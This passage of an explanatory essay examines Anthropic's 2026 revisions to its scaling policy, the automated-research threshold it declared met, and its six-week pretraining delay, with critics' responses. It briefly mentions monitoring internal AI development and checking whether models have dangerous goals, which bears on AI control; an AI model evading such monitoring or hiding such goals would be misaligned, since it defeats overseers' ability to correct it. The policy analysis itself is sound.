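Defenders could reply that the policy had always been open to revision. The board changed it through Anthropic's published procedure, and the company explained its reasons publicly. In version 2.0, Anthropic had warned that it might lower its own requirements if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Its reasoning was that its models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government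 to regulate.

That footnote gave readers much clearer notice than version 1.0, whose emergency clause covered something closer to a rogue state. But Anthropic did not rely on the footnote in February 2026. By its own account, the situation it was worried about had not arisen, so it dropped the general rule without meeting the conditions for the exception.

Karnofsky had considered waiting until the exception applied. He decided against it partly because staff would have had to work towards two incompatible plans, the ambitious safeguards of the old policy and the more achievable goals of the new one. He also expected that using the exception would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could drop commitments as soon as those commitments became inconvenient. He thought a reasoned revision in advance would set a better example. But other developers could easily have drawn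 the same lesson from the revision, which Anthropic made because it expected the commitment to become very inconvenient.

Karnofsky also wished that people would judge the changes on their merits, without a strong presumption against loosening a commitment. That would be reasonable for an operating manual, but in 2023 Anthropic had wanted credit for a commitment, which differs from a description of current plans mainly because of that presumption. Karnofsky accepted part of this criticism, writing that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone.

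Anthropic therefore did not breach the policy by changing it. But this answers only the narrowest form of the complaint, because the amendment procedure would have allowed almost any change.

### A threshold met in November 2026

Less than nine months after the withdrawal, Anthropic reached one of the thresholds that had worried Karnofsky. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in an update to its share prospectus, filed on 10 November, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

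By then the threshold had two alternative tests. One was whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which models did not seem close to doing. The other was whether the pace of AI progress had doubled, or would double, to two years' progress in one, for reasons that plausibly had a lot to do with automated research.

The judgement was close, and outsiders could not fully check it. Zinner reported that METR had reviewed Anthropic's August figures with access to the confidential version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of double. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The November decision was based on forecasts, some of which Anthropic kept confidential.

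Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, which a projected doubling was also enough to meet and which triggered a requirement for at least ASL-4 security. If that version had still been in force, Anthropic would probably have had to hold back the models it expected until it could protect them from governments. Karnofsky was therefore right that the old rule would soon become very burdensome. To critics, the same fact shows that Anthropic removed the rule shortly before it would have had to follow it.

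Under version 3.4, once the threshold is met, the competitor appendix applies and Anthropic plans to do more security research, monitor AI development inside the company more closely and check more thoroughly whether models have dangerous goals. Meeting the threshold does not by itself require a pause.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model. In the key passage, quoted on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. It had therefore moved pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He added that no safety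 or security incident had prompted the decision.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The pause was to last until the company's filters against misuse improved.

The two measures closely resemble the 2023 commitment, which made training wait for security and release wait for protection against misuse. But Anthropic adopted them as a new decision, having withdrawn the 2023 clause nine months earlier. The appendix on competitors did not clearly require them either. Amodei wrote that leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that nobody else would soon have a comparable model.

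In some ways the delay went further than version 1.0 would have required. At ASL-3, the old policy let training resume once the security was ready, whether or not the company had improved the model's alignment. It also did not require Anthropic to tell anyone about a pause. But the company chose the new standard itself, did not say in the announcement how it would measure compliance, and could drop the standard without amending anything.

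Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Nolan reported that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Amodei wanted the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

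The company's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened. Investors may have been reacting to other news as well, and a short delay with a planned end is much easier to accept than the open-ended pause that Karnofsky had feared. Still, the rise is some evidence against the idea that shareholders will always object when a company stops for safety.

Anthropic also faced pressure to do more to slow AI development. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how advanced AI might develop, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. The group wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show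 China that the United States was serious about negotiating a slowdown. It thought making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first, AI would bring great benefits, and he believed that companies could build it safely. He added, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserted that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs, without really arguing for it. Amodei did not say what evidence would change his mind. Anthropic could, however, extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.
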